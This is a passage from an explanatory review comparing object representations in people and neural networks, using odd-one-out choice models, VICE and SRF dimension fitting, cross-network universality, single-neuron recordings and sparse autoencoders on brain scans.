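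The theory is compatible with the digit experiment, since recognising digits is easy and the researchers deliberately pushed some of the networks towards a different solution. It is harder to reconcile with the assumption behind the score of 0.09, that networks pack the same features in unrelated ways. If a hard task makes most units necessary, two networks should pack their features similarly. Measuring how many units real tasks require would help to settle this, but Yamins and Nayebi haven't yet done so.

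It is also unknown whether brains are free of redundant units, or whether training tends to produce the rare exceptions. The theorems concern two solutions to the same task, but people don't learn to see by sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Among the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested in 2022, those that did better at that task agreed with people almost no more than the others did. Höfling and colleagues cite evidence that better performance has stopped making vision models more like brains, which suggests that the newest models use solutions that brains don't.

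## What happens when people and a network get the same task and the same analysis?

Mahner and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the shared properties that RSA and CKA scores leave out. They gave people and the image classifier VGG-16 the same odd-one-out task, used the same method to infer dimensions from both sets of choices, and compared the dimensions.

### From choices to dimensions

The human data were 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that Hebart and colleagues collected for 1,854 kinds of object. VGG-16 only classifies photographs, so Mahner and colleagues had to simulate its choices. They ran 13 photographs of each kind of object through the network, 24,102 in all, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. They then simulated 20 million choices. For each one, they compared three photographs, found the pair whose activations had the largest dot product, and picked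 the remaining photograph as the odd one out.

The next step is to look for a short list of weights for each object that would explain the choices. If wᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that i and j form the most similar pair, with k as the odd one out, is

p(i, j) = exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·wₖ) + exp(wⱼ·wₖ)]

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) fitted such a model to an early batch of 1.45 million human choices. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

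loss = −Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ Σ w

The first sum is large when the weights make the actual choices improbable. The second penalizes the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. No weight can be negative, so each object ends up with positive weights on a few dimensions and roughly zero on the rest.

Mahner and colleagues used a later version of the method, *VICE* (2022). It replaces the fixed penalty with a statistical assumption that most weights are close to zero and estimates how certain each weight is. It then discards any dimension on which too few objects have a weight clearly above zero, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the number of dimensions in advance.

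Both sets of choices are small samples. The simulated choices cover about one in 117,000 possible triplets of photographs. But with 70 dimensions, the 24,102 photographs have only about 1.7 million weights, so there are roughly 12 simulated choices per weight, compared with about 37 in the human data.

### A ladybird, a tomato and a cat

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "red", and the method gives three objects these weights:

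| Object | People (animal, red) | Network (animal, red) |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybird | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Tomato | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Cat | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

For people, the dot product is 4 for ladybird and cat, 1 for ladybird and tomato, and 0 for tomato and cat. The probability that the ladybird and cat are the most similar pair, which makes the tomato the odd one out, is therefore e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6/58.3 = 0.94. For the network, the dot product is 4 for ladybird and tomato and 1 for ladybird and cat, so the cat is the odd one out with the same probability.

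Mahner and colleagues find which dimension a choice depends on by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the probability of that choice. The network's choice to pair the ladybird with the tomato depended on "red". Removing that dimension lowers the probability of the pairing from 0.94 to 0.21, and the tomato becomes the most likely odd one out, as it is for people. Removing "animal" instead raises the probability slightly, to 0.96.

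The test can also show when people and the network make the same choice for different reasons. In a hypothetical triplet of a ladybird, a red parrot and a banana, the parrot has the same weights as the ladybird and the banana has only zeros. Both people and the network would pick the banana with a probability of 0.99. Removing "red" lowers this to 0.96 for people but to 0.58 for the network, and removing "animal" does the reverse. Comparing only the choices would show perfect agreement on this triplet.

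This test changes only the weights fitted to the choices, not the brain or network that made them, so it works equally well for both. For the same reason, it doesn't show what a person would choose if they could no longer see red.

Banning negative weights helps give the dimensions a definite meaning. Rotating the axes leaves dot products unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine where the axes should point. But in the human column, the cat lies exactly on the "animal" axis and the tomato exactly on the "red" one, so any rotation would give at least one of them a negative weight. When no object lies exactly on an axis, the axes can rotate somewhat without making any weight negative, and the penalty on the weights helps determine their direction.

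### VGG-16 and people compared

The method found 68 dimensions in the human choices and 70 in VGG-16's. The overall RSA correlation between the two systems was 0.55. Mahner and colleagues then looked for the human counterpart of each network dimension by correlating their weights across objects, and the best matches reached 0.80. It took 40 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance the two systems shared, so their agreement depended on more than one or two obvious distinctions such as living and non-living.

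VGG-16 relies mostly on visual properties, while people rely mostly on semantic ones (what a thing is). Mahner and colleagues also checked four other networks and found that their dimensions were mostly visual too.

Heatmaps and synthesised images gave no sign that the network's "animal" dimension also responded to cages and mesh. These standard visualisations generally made the network's dimensions look sound. The comparison with people was a harder test because it tested a prediction for every object. If two dimensions both stand for "animal", an object with a high weight on one should have a high weight on the other. Cages and mesh did not fit this prediction, and neither did some of the animal pictures.

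This comparison comes close to meeting all three requirements for a direct one, although the stimuli only partly overlap.

### Models that can answer the question

VGG-16 learned from labelled photographs, and its choices were simulations. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the question to two models that can answer it, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old. Each made 4.7 million choices on triplets that mirrored the human ones. Gemini saw the photographs, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of them. Du and colleagues then fitted dimensions with the 2019 method and tested how well these predicted further choices by the same system:

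| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of predicted and measured similarity, for 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Each model has the same number of dimensions as the human data by design. Du and colleagues kept the top 66 for each model to match the human data, because further dimensions added little.

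People, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular, spherical and grid-like objects, while the models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. This is nearly the opposite of the result for VGG-16. ChatGPT-3.5 may have lacked some visual dimensions because the descriptions left out the relevant details. That can't explain the dimensions missing from Gemini, although it did have a few for colour and shape. A visual bias may therefore be typical of image classifiers, and networks trained largely on text may have the opposite bias.

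In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 77 models with up to 42 billion weights. They argue that asking people and models the same question is a "species-fair" comparison. It also avoids having to choose which part of a model to compare, a choice for which there is no general rule. Each model answered about 35,000 questions on 128 objects. The researchers then measured how much of the human arrangement of those objects the model's arrangement could explain after rotation, scaling and shifting.

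Models trained to follow instructions were significantly closer to people, while the number of weights made little difference. Instruction training may change how a model represents objects, or it may simply help the model answer the question as intended. A model that often fails to do this will give noisy answers, which will make its arrangement of the objects look less human regardless of how it represents them.

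The "species-fair" test also differed between people and models. The people had seen three pictures and picked the odd one out. The models read three words and said which of two was more like the third, and a different algorithm turned their answers into an arrangement. Studdiford and colleagues report that both versions of the task and analysis give comparable results, so these differences are a smaller problem, but using words instead of pictures could still affect how much colour matters.

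Researchers have also trained models on the human dimensions. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) used the removal test to find the most influential human dimension for each triplet. A language model then wrote a justification based on that dimension, and the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, to produce the justification followed by the human choice. On 453,642 new triplets, the trained models matched human choices 56.2 to 57.0% of the time. This was more often than the versions without this training, but less often than the "teacher" that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to human choices without justifications, which matched 61.7% of the time.

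A model trained this way may learn to write human-sounding reasons without using them to choose. The reasons are also guesses, because the removal test identifies the dimension that matters most in a model of thousands of people's choices, and nobody asked the person who made a particular choice why they made it.

### Dimensions that recur across 162 networks

If networks differ in their biases, it would help to know which dimensions most of them share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs, 12 of each of the 1,854 objects. They skipped the simulated choices. For each network, they calculated a similarity matrix S from the activations and looked for non-negative weights W that reproduce it:

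S ≈ WWᵀ

In other words, the similarity of two photographs is again the dot product of their weights. Each network had 50 dimensions.

To measure how far a dimension recurs, they paired the dimensions of every two networks one to one, choosing the pairing with the best total match. The match between two dimensions with weights u and v over the photographs is

match = (u·v)² / (‖u‖² ‖v‖²)

If the weights for three photographs are (2, 1, 0) in one network and (1, 1, 0) in another, the match is 3²/(5 × 2) = 0.9. A dimension's universality is its average match across the other 161 networks. Any two sets of non-negative weights overlap a little, so the researchers shuffled the photographs to estimate the match expected by chance and corrected for it.

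The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two analyses of the same network typically agreed at only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached about 64% of the achievable score. Bigger networks and better classifiers didn't have more of these dimensions.

People then looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. Among the least shared dimensions, 78% had no recognisable theme. Among the most shared, only 4% had none, and 80% grouped photographs by meaning, alone or together with appearance. The remaining 16% or so were purely visual. That share hardly changed between the least and most shared dimensions, so semantic dimensions mainly replaced uninterpretable ones as sharing increased.

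The shared dimensions were also more human-like. Mahner and colleagues split each network's 50 dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half, and used each half to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The more universal half predicted 42% of choices correctly and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Networks with higher average universality also tended to predict people's choices more accurately (a correlation of 0.76). Universality rose in eight of nine networks after extra training to match human similarity judgements.

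These results qualify the visual bias in VGG-16 but don't overturn it. They suggest that a typical network has a set of largely semantic dimensions that it shares with people and many other networks, alongside dimensions of its own. But its own dimensions contribute just as much to its similarity matrix. The correlation between a dimension's universality and the accuracy lost by removing it from the reconstruction was 0.01. A network can therefore have the semantic dimensions and still arrange objects differently from people, because its other dimensions also affect the arrangement.

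The advantage of the universal half is also small. People's choices are predictable only about 67% of the time, so 42% is about a quarter of the way from chance to that ceiling, and 37% is about a tenth. Researchers built these networks for tasks people care about, using photographs of everyday objects, so networks built for other purposes might share other dimensions.

### One method for choices, brains and networks

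A related method by Mahner and colleagues, similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), takes any table of non-negative similarities as its input. These can come from human choices, brain recordings or a network's activations. For odd-one-out choices, the similarity of two objects is based on how often people kept them together:

s = (c + 1) / (m + 2)

Here m is the number of triplets that contained both objects, and c is the number in which people chose them as the most similar pair. If a pair appeared in eight triplets and people chose it in five, its similarity is (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme values when a pair appeared only once or twice. SRF then finds non-negative weights whose dot products reproduce the similarities, ignoring pairs that never appeared.

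The number of dimensions is harder to choose. One way is to hide some similarities, fit the rest with different numbers of dimensions, and keep the number that best predicts the hidden ones, but this is a fair test only if the fitted similarities don't determine the hidden ones. Suppose there is one dimension and three objects have weights 2, 3 and 1. The first object's similarities to itself and the other two are 4, 6 and 2, which is enough to work out that the other two have a similarity of 3. Hiding the 3 therefore doesn't test the fit, and this kind of leak tends to favour too many dimensions. SRF avoids this by fitting too few similarities at a time to determine the hidden ones.

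On the human odd-one-out data, SRF selected 35 dimensions, which predicted 63.97% of new choices, compared with 64.12% for the published set of 66. Evidently, quite different numbers of dimensions can predict people's choices about equally well, so the similarity between the counts for people (68) and VGG-16 (70) means little. Checking whether a particular dimension, such as "animal", appears under each method would be more informative.

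SRF also makes it easier to test for a known property. A similarity matrix adds up the contributions of every dimension, so RSA may miss a property, such as whether things are alive, that accounts for only a small part of the matrix. SRF separates the contributions first. In simulations with known properties, it detected them at much higher noise levels than RSA did, especially when a property contributed little to the matrix.

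The method found interpretable dimensions in human judgements, word associations, recordings from monkey brains, human fMRI data and the image model CLIP. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis from different starting points, the dimensions had a reliability above 0.82 in every dataset. Being able to apply the same analysis to brains, behaviour and networks addresses one of the hardest requirements to meet. But the measurements still differ, and a noisy fMRI matrix may yield fewer or vaguer dimensions than a clean matrix of network activations.

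### Averaged people and simulated choices

The human dimensions describe a population, because the 4.7 million choices came from 12,340 people, or about 380 each, while a network's choices come from a single system. If half of people pair the ladybird with the cat and half pair it with the tomato, the fitted weights will describe a person who is equally likely to choose either, though there may be no such person. A network that always pairs the ladybird with the tomato would differ from this average but agree with half the participants.

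Estimating a full set of dimensions for one person is impractical with 1,854 objects. At 66 dimensions each, the objects have about 122,000 weights, and even one choice per weight would take about 170 hours at five seconds a choice. Smaller sets are more practical. Studdiford and colleagues estimate the number of choices needed by multiplying the number of objects, the number of dimensions and the base-2 logarithm of the number of objects. For their 128 objects and 30 dimensions, that is 128 × 30 × 7, or about 26,900. For 48 objects and 10 dimensions, it would be about 2,700, which one person could complete in about four hours. Researchers could then check whether a network differs from individual people more than those people differ from each other.

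VGG-16 may also not have done the same task as people. Its choices were calculated from one layer with a formula, and another layer or formula could have produced different ones. Du and colleagues tested how much the method of obtaining choices matters in two newer models. They asked each model for its choices and also calculated choices from the cosine similarity of its activations. The similarity matrices from the two methods had a correlation of 0.55 for the language model Llama 3.1, but only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. Qwen2-VL's results were much closer to people's when it was asked for its choices (a correlation of 0.70) than when they were calculated (0.42), while for Llama 3.1 the method made hardly any difference (0.51 against 0.49).

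A model can seem more or less human depending on how researchers obtain its choices. For VGG-16, the visual bias is best understood as a property of the similarities in one layer. That property still matters to a researcher asking what the activations represent. The human choices are then harder to interpret, because they reflect what people decide to pay attention to as well as how they represent the objects. The gains from a linear transformation in Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 study also suggest that some of the disagreement comes from how heavily a layer weights each property.

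### Context and the choice of task

How similar two things seem to a person depends on what else is in view. The 2019 paper gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine, because both are drinks. The odd-one-out model can handle this with fixed weights, as long as milk is more similar to wine than to a tomato, and more similar to a tomato than to a table.

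It can't handle a context that changes the weights. Suppose a bowl of strawberries in the background triples the importance of "red" for people and halves that of "animal". In the ladybird example, the dot product for ladybird and tomato rises from 1 to 3, and the one for ladybird and cat falls from 4 to 2. People now choose the cat as the odd one out with a probability of 0.71. This matches the network's choice, although no underlying dimensions have changed.

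Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model of this kind. It calculates the similarity of two images as

s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ

where the x's are the images' activations after a learned transformation, and A is a matrix that the model calculates from a fourth image, the context. In one triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picked the dog, because the other two are vehicles. When the context was a deer, people's choice was the canoe, and so was the context-sensitive model's. Across six vision models, allowing for context improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15%.

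That figure probably exaggerates how much context matters in an ordinary odd-one-out task. The people in this dataset saw an image in the centre of a grid and picked the two most similar to it from the eight images around it. Born and colleagues then made triplets from the two chosen images and one rejected image, and counted the rejected one as the odd one out. People based their choices entirely on the central image, so a model that ignored it was bound to do badly.

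The choice of objects shown together still limits what the comparison with VGG-16 can show. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 usually have little in common, so people can often choose by broad category. With three breeds of dog, they would have to rely on size, colour or shape, and their choices might look much more visual. VGG-16 was tested on the same kind of random triplets, so the difference between people and the network is real for that mixture of objects, but its size could change with a different mixture.

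Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used a narrower set of objects and a different task. People and several models compared pairs from a set of 360 rock photographs and rated how similar the rocks looked on a scale from 1 to 9. GPT-4o's ratings yielded dimensions that closely matched human ones for lightness (0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86). Sanders and colleagues point out that two systems can share dimensions but have different similarity matrices if they weight those dimensions differently.

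A single task may also give a poor idea of a model's concepts in general. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared tasks such as listing an object's features and choosing between objects. People's concepts had much the same structure across tasks, while the structure estimated for a language model depended more on the task. The models were early ones, and newer models may be more consistent. If the result still holds, dimensions found with the odd-one-out task are less likely to apply to other tasks for a network than for a person.

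The human dimensions seem to apply beyond the odd-one-out task. *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used the 66 dimensions derived from those choices to predict brain responses to photographs. This required estimating new weights for every picture, because the original set has only one picture per object and a green apple shouldn't get the same weight on "red" as a red one.

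### Tidy dimensions and matching after the fact

The constraints that make dimensions easy to interpret could also make them look more orderly than the systems they describe. Since weights can't be negative, a scale with two meaningful ends, such as light and dark, may need two dimensions. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't recover features in superposition or concepts with several levels of abstraction. The SRF paper warns that if an analysis has too many dimensions, the extra ones may fit noise and still seem to have a coherent theme.

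But the constraints don't guarantee dimensions that people can interpret. Nearly four fifths of the least shared dimensions in the 162 networks had no theme that people could recognise, even though they came from the same non-negative analysis as the others. The constraints are also the same for people and networks, so they can't easily explain why one has more visual dimensions than the other. They might still hide a difference if both systems have properties that no non-negative dimension can represent.

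Matching dimensions between people and the network is a weaker point, because these studies fit each system separately and look for counterparts afterwards. With 68 human dimensions and 70 in the network, there are 4,760 possible pairs, and some will match by luck. Luck can't account for the strongest matches, such as one with a correlation of 0.80. Over 1,854 objects, even the best of 4,760 unrelated pairs would usually have a correlation of only about 0.1, or somewhat more because the weights are so unevenly spread.

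Weak matches are harder to interpret, because a network may spread over several dimensions what people represent in one. Du and colleagues suggest that people lack a separate "vegetable" dimension because their "food" dimension already covers vegetables. If a network divides food into vegetables, fruit and drinks, each of its dimensions will match the human one only partly, and a strict one-to-one pairing will leave two of the three without a counterpart. A similar problem arose with the rocks. With eight dimensions, GPT-4o's match to the human red–green dimension was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 when Sanders and colleagues allowed ten dimensions and rotated them towards the human ones. The model already had the information, but it was spread over several dimensions.

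A poor match between human and network dimensions can mean that one system lacks a property or that it divides the property up differently. To tell these apart, researchers can try to predict each human dimension from a combination of network dimensions as well as from the best single one. For SRF, Mahner and colleagues propose a more thorough solution, in which both systems are analysed together and their shared and system-specific dimensions are estimated at the same time.

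## Can methods built for networks be applied to the human brain?

Mahner and colleagues explained that direct comparisons are lacking because researchers typically can't apply methods for interpreting networks to people. Several groups have still tried, by looking for the words and pictures that activate single human neurons, designing images to activate a chosen brain region, and training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on brain scans. They have often used a trained network to make up for the limited human data.

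### Single neurons in patients

Neuroscientists have long looked for the inputs that most activate a single human neuron. Their best-known find is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which Lad and colleagues describe as responding to the actress across different views and contexts. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026) cite a 2009 report of neurons that represent a concept, such as Luke Skywalker, whichever sense the information comes through. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells, and these cells resemble the ideal interpretable unit.

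More recent studies have found that other neurons contribute alongside concept cells. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who were comparing pictures. After pre-screening, they identified 597 neurons whose activity depended on the picture and 200 whose activity depended on the context. The two groups were largely separate. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, found that reading a pronoun such as "she" reactivates the representation of the person it refers to.

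Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, tested many words instead of a few familiar people. They recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. They replaced each word with an embedding, a vector that a model derives from the contexts in which the word occurs, and grouped the vectors into nine domains, such as food, animals and actions. Of the neurons, 48 (17%) responded selectively to at least one domain. A classifier using these neurons' activity identified the domain of new words 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The neurons became less selective when people heard the same words in random order, so they seem to respond to a word's meaning in its sentence.

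*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) reports on 498 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, recorded while 15 patients listened to 47 minutes of stories. A typical neuron responded to several unrelated groups of words. When the team sorted the neural responses into 13 groups, the top words in only one group were significantly closer in meaning than random words, and in four groups they were significantly further apart.

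These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Jamali and colleagues, who studied a different part of the brain with a different test. A neuron that fires for "bank", "ladder" and "horse" would show little preference for any of the nine domains they compared, so it could be among the 239 neurons that showed no selectivity.

Yan and Hayden take the mixed responses as support for superposition in the brain. This is a weaker inference, because a simple rotation can make units polysemantic even if a layer has no more features than units. The responses also come partly from a model, which the team used to map a neuron's preferences by predicting its response to 50,000 nouns, although the patients had heard only 7,346 words in total, including repeats.

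They also found that single neurons changed their preferences from story to story, but the arrangement of words across the whole population stayed similar. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports the same pattern in bilingual people, whose single neurons responded differently to a phrase in each language. If this is typical, a label for a single neuron may hold only in one context, and similarity between whole patterns of activity is a better basis for comparing brains with networks.

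Researchers have also studied neurons while people speak. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) found that some neurons tracked parts of speech or grammatical relations between words, and others tracked the structure of the whole sentence. According to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), the study's eight patients were having ordinary conversations, and neural activity just before they spoke predicted many properties of what they said.

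Researchers can measure the selectivity of human neurons much as they do for network units, but for far fewer of them. Each of these studies covered at most a few thousand neurons, whereas OpenAI described every unit in GPT-2 XL.

### Images designed to drive neurons and brain regions

Researchers can't use gradient ascent without a neuron's derivatives, but they can use a search that needs only a score for each picture. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) evaluates such a method for macaque monkeys. A generative network turns lists of numbers into pictures, the monkey looks at them, and a genetic algorithm varies and recombines the lists whose pictures made the neuron fire most. After many rounds, the pictures usually make the neuron fire much more strongly than at the start.

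Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two of these searches at once for each recording site, using a similar algorithm. One used a generator that draws textures, and the other used a generator that draws realistic objects. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second. A search succeeded if the firing rate rose significantly:

| Visual area, from early to late | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
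|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The choice of generator therefore limits what a search can find. If the researchers had used only the object generator, they might have concluded that the method fails in V1.

Using two generators also helps to interpret neurons that seem polysemantic, such as Wang and Ponce's example of a neuron that responds to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. In one search at a site in the inferotemporal cortex, one generator produced a brown curved surface and the other produced a bird-like creature on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curved edge. Such a neuron may therefore be responding to a small pattern shared by apparently unrelated things. The average effect was small, however. On one similarity measure, the two final images from the same site scored 0.414, compared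 with 0.397 for images from different sites. Wang and Ponce also don't rule out superposition.

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, carried out a version of this experiment on people. A scanner is too slow and noisy for a long search, so they searched in a model. They trained networks to predict the fMRI responses of eight people, then used the networks to choose photographs and synthesise images for three regions that respond to faces, bodies and words. When they scanned six new people, the images predicted to produce the highest responses produced higher responses in all three regions than those predicted to produce average ones.

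The synthesised images activated the face and body regions no more than the best photographs did, and activated the word region less. In a second session, Gu and colleagues designed images for each person's face region. These images tended to activate the region more than images designed for other participants, but the difference wasn't significant.

The experiment's final test used real brains, so it could have shown that the model was wrong. Lad and colleagues instead used a model for both the search and the test. They took networks trained to predict the responses of 643 monkey neurons. For each simulated neuron, they selected the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, that it responded to most. A language model described what the photographs had in common, and an image generator drew new pictures from the description. In V4, the later visual area, the new pictures drove 96.1% of the simulated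 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs, compared with about 10% for random photographs. The descriptions summarise the simulated neurons well, but the test can't show whether the simulations differ from the real neurons.

### Decomposing brain scans

The most complete attempt to transfer a method from networks to people is by Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*. They used fMRI data from eight people, each of whom had seen about 10,000 photographs, and followed these steps:

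1. They divided each person's visual cortex into regions and broke down the responses in each region into patterns across its voxels. They did this with SAEs and with three older methods, including independent component analysis (ICA).
2. For each pattern, they collected the photographs that activated it most.
3. For the patterns whose photographs looked most alike, one model captioned the photographs and another proposed 5 to 10 descriptions of what they had in common. After merging duplicates, about 1,300 candidate concepts remained.
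4. A model that processes images and text then judged which concepts applied to each photograph. It checked every positive answer a second time with a different prompt.
5. They scored every pattern against every concept, using half of the images to choose the best match and the other half to evaluate it.

The score is the share of a pattern's top images that show the concept, multiplied by up to 2 if the concept is rare. The top images are those that produced the highest 0.2% of a person's measured responses, which is at most about 20 responses. If 6 out of 20 show a rare concept, the share is 0.3 and the score can reach 0.6.

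Wasserman and colleagues also used a trained encoder, a network that predicts fMRI responses from images, to add predicted responses to about 120,000 photographs that nobody in the scanner had seen. The table gives the average number of concepts per person that scored above 0.5 for at least one pattern:

| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
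| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |

With measured data alone, SAEs matched more than twice as many concepts as single voxels. This suggests an SAE can find useful patterns even in a small brain dataset. The patterns in a region that responds to bodies included ones for surfing, tennis, tooth brushing and hands. Those in a region that responds to places distinguished landscapes from commercial buildings and stone architecture.

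But the 104 concepts are only about 8% of the candidates, and 18 scored above 0.8. The patterns also overlapped heavily in meaning, since about 9,000 SAE patterns scored above 0.5 for at most a few hundred concepts. As with network units, the top images can mislead, because a "tennis" pattern might respond to raised arms or to figures on a plain green background.

The concepts also differed between people. In the body region, 84% of concepts recurred between pairs of people and 61% recurred in all eight. Some overlap would occur by chance, and the overlap between pairs was significantly above chance in only two of the nine regions.

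The predicted responses are harder to interpret. The number of concepts from ICA rose from 11 to 207 when Wasserman and colleagues added them, perhaps because an encoder's output contains less noise than a scan. But the encoder can make responses look more orderly than they are, for example if it predicts the same response to every beach. Wasserman and colleagues also checked their explanations on measured data, but the final score averages the scores for measured and predicted responses. A concept that scored 0.3 on the measured data and 0.8 on the predicted data would pass with 0.55.

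Even a perfect decomposition of fMRI data wouldn't show what single neurons respond to. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond only to faces and the other half only to food. The voxel responds to both, so it looks polysemantic although none of its neurons are. An SAE that separates the two would undo mixing by the scanner, whereas an SAE applied to a network separates features that the units themselves mix.

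### Describing the brain with a model's features

An alternative is to train the SAE on a network, where data are plentiful, and use its features to predict brain responses. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, did this with scans of eight people who each heard 200 sentences three times. The same sentences went through the language model Gemma 2 2B, and an SAE converted the activations into features. The researchers averaged each feature over a sentence, selected a few that helped to predict a voxel, and fitted a weighted sum:

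ŷ = b + w₀s + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here ŷ is the voxel's predicted response, the f's are the selected features, and the w's and b are fitted numbers. s is surprisal, the average of −log p over the sentence, where p is the probability the language model gave each token. Surprisal is high for sentences that are hard to predict, and people tend to find these sentences harder to process.

The best SAE predicted voxels nearly as well as the model's ordinary activations, using an average of only 18 features per voxel. That makes the result much easier to interpret than an encoding model with 2,304 weights, one for each unit. For example, in a group of voxels already known to respond to abstract sentences, a feature for emotions and relationships raised the predicted response in 144 of the 160 voxels tested, and one for scenery lowered it in 156. Another group responded mainly to difficulty,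 and surprisal alone predicted these voxels as well as the full set of features.

Lepori and colleagues also identified voxels that respond to sentences about people. They started from a cluster of 32 and searched for others with a similar profile. In the five people who had more than three such voxels, 80% lay in an area linked to reasoning about other people's thoughts, even though the search didn't use location.

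The SAE had learned its features in nested sets. The first set has to approximate the activations by itself, and each later set adds finer detail. Features from the first 128, about 0.4% of the total, were by far the most useful for predicting brain responses. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain and the language model share broad features more than idiosyncratic ones. They acknowledge that the result could also arise because a voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and so loses fine distinctions. The small number of sentences may also contribute, since a feature active in only two or three of them provides very little data for fitting.

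Some features that predict brain activity well have little to do with meaning. Two of the most common were active on the first token of every sentence, so their average over a sentence was higher when it had fewer tokens. Every sentence had the same number of words, but the model splits rare words into several tokens, so the features indirectly measured how common the words were. People's brains probably respond to rare words, but it would be wrong to conclude that brains count tokens.

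Earlier work on vision used a simpler match. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models and found the single feature that best matched each voxel. It measured the match by the cosine similarity between their standardised responses to thousands of photographs, which is equivalent to a correlation. The highest value was 0.76, but the average over voxels was about 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of a voxel's variation, although noise in the scans would lower the correlation even for a perfect match.

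The matches still made sense, since in one model the features that best matched regions for faces, bodies, places, words and food were most active for pictures of those things. But a weighted combination of the model's activations predicted the voxels better than single features did, with an average similarity of 0.34. This result and the 18 features per voxel in the language study suggest that voxels and features seldom correspond one to one.

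### Finding only what the model already has

Describing the brain with a model's features makes the comparison partly circular. Suppose a voxel's response to an object is

y = 3 × (food) + 2 × (familiar)

where each property is 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. If the model has a feature for food but none for familiarity, and the two properties are independent and equally common, the fitted weight for food will be 3. The prediction will explain 9/(9 + 4), or about 69%, of the variation. Familiarity ends up in the error, where it looks like noise. If familiar objects are more often edible, some of its effect will also be added to the weight for food.

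Because real noise changes from one repetition to the next and a response to familiarity doesn't, repeating the stimuli can show that something is missing, but not what it is. Lepori and colleagues encountered this problem with a group of voxels that responded reliably to sentences but didn't fit the known dimensions of difficulty and abstractness. Apart from the cluster for people, neither surprisal nor the language model's features predicted many of these voxels well. The poorly predicted voxels may represent something the model lacks, or something the model represents in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

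The studies differ in how far they avoid the problem:

| Study | Source of the candidate properties | Could it find a property that the model lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | Features of a language model | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Features of vision models | No |
| Jamali and colleagues | Groups of word embeddings | Not in the test of nine domains |
| Gu and colleagues | A trained model of each region | Only by accident |
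| Wang and Ponce | The neuron's own firing | Yes, if a generator can draw it |
| Wasserman and colleagues, measured data | fMRI responses | Yes, but a model has to name it |
| Wasserman and colleagues, with predicted data | fMRI responses and a trained encoder | Less easily |

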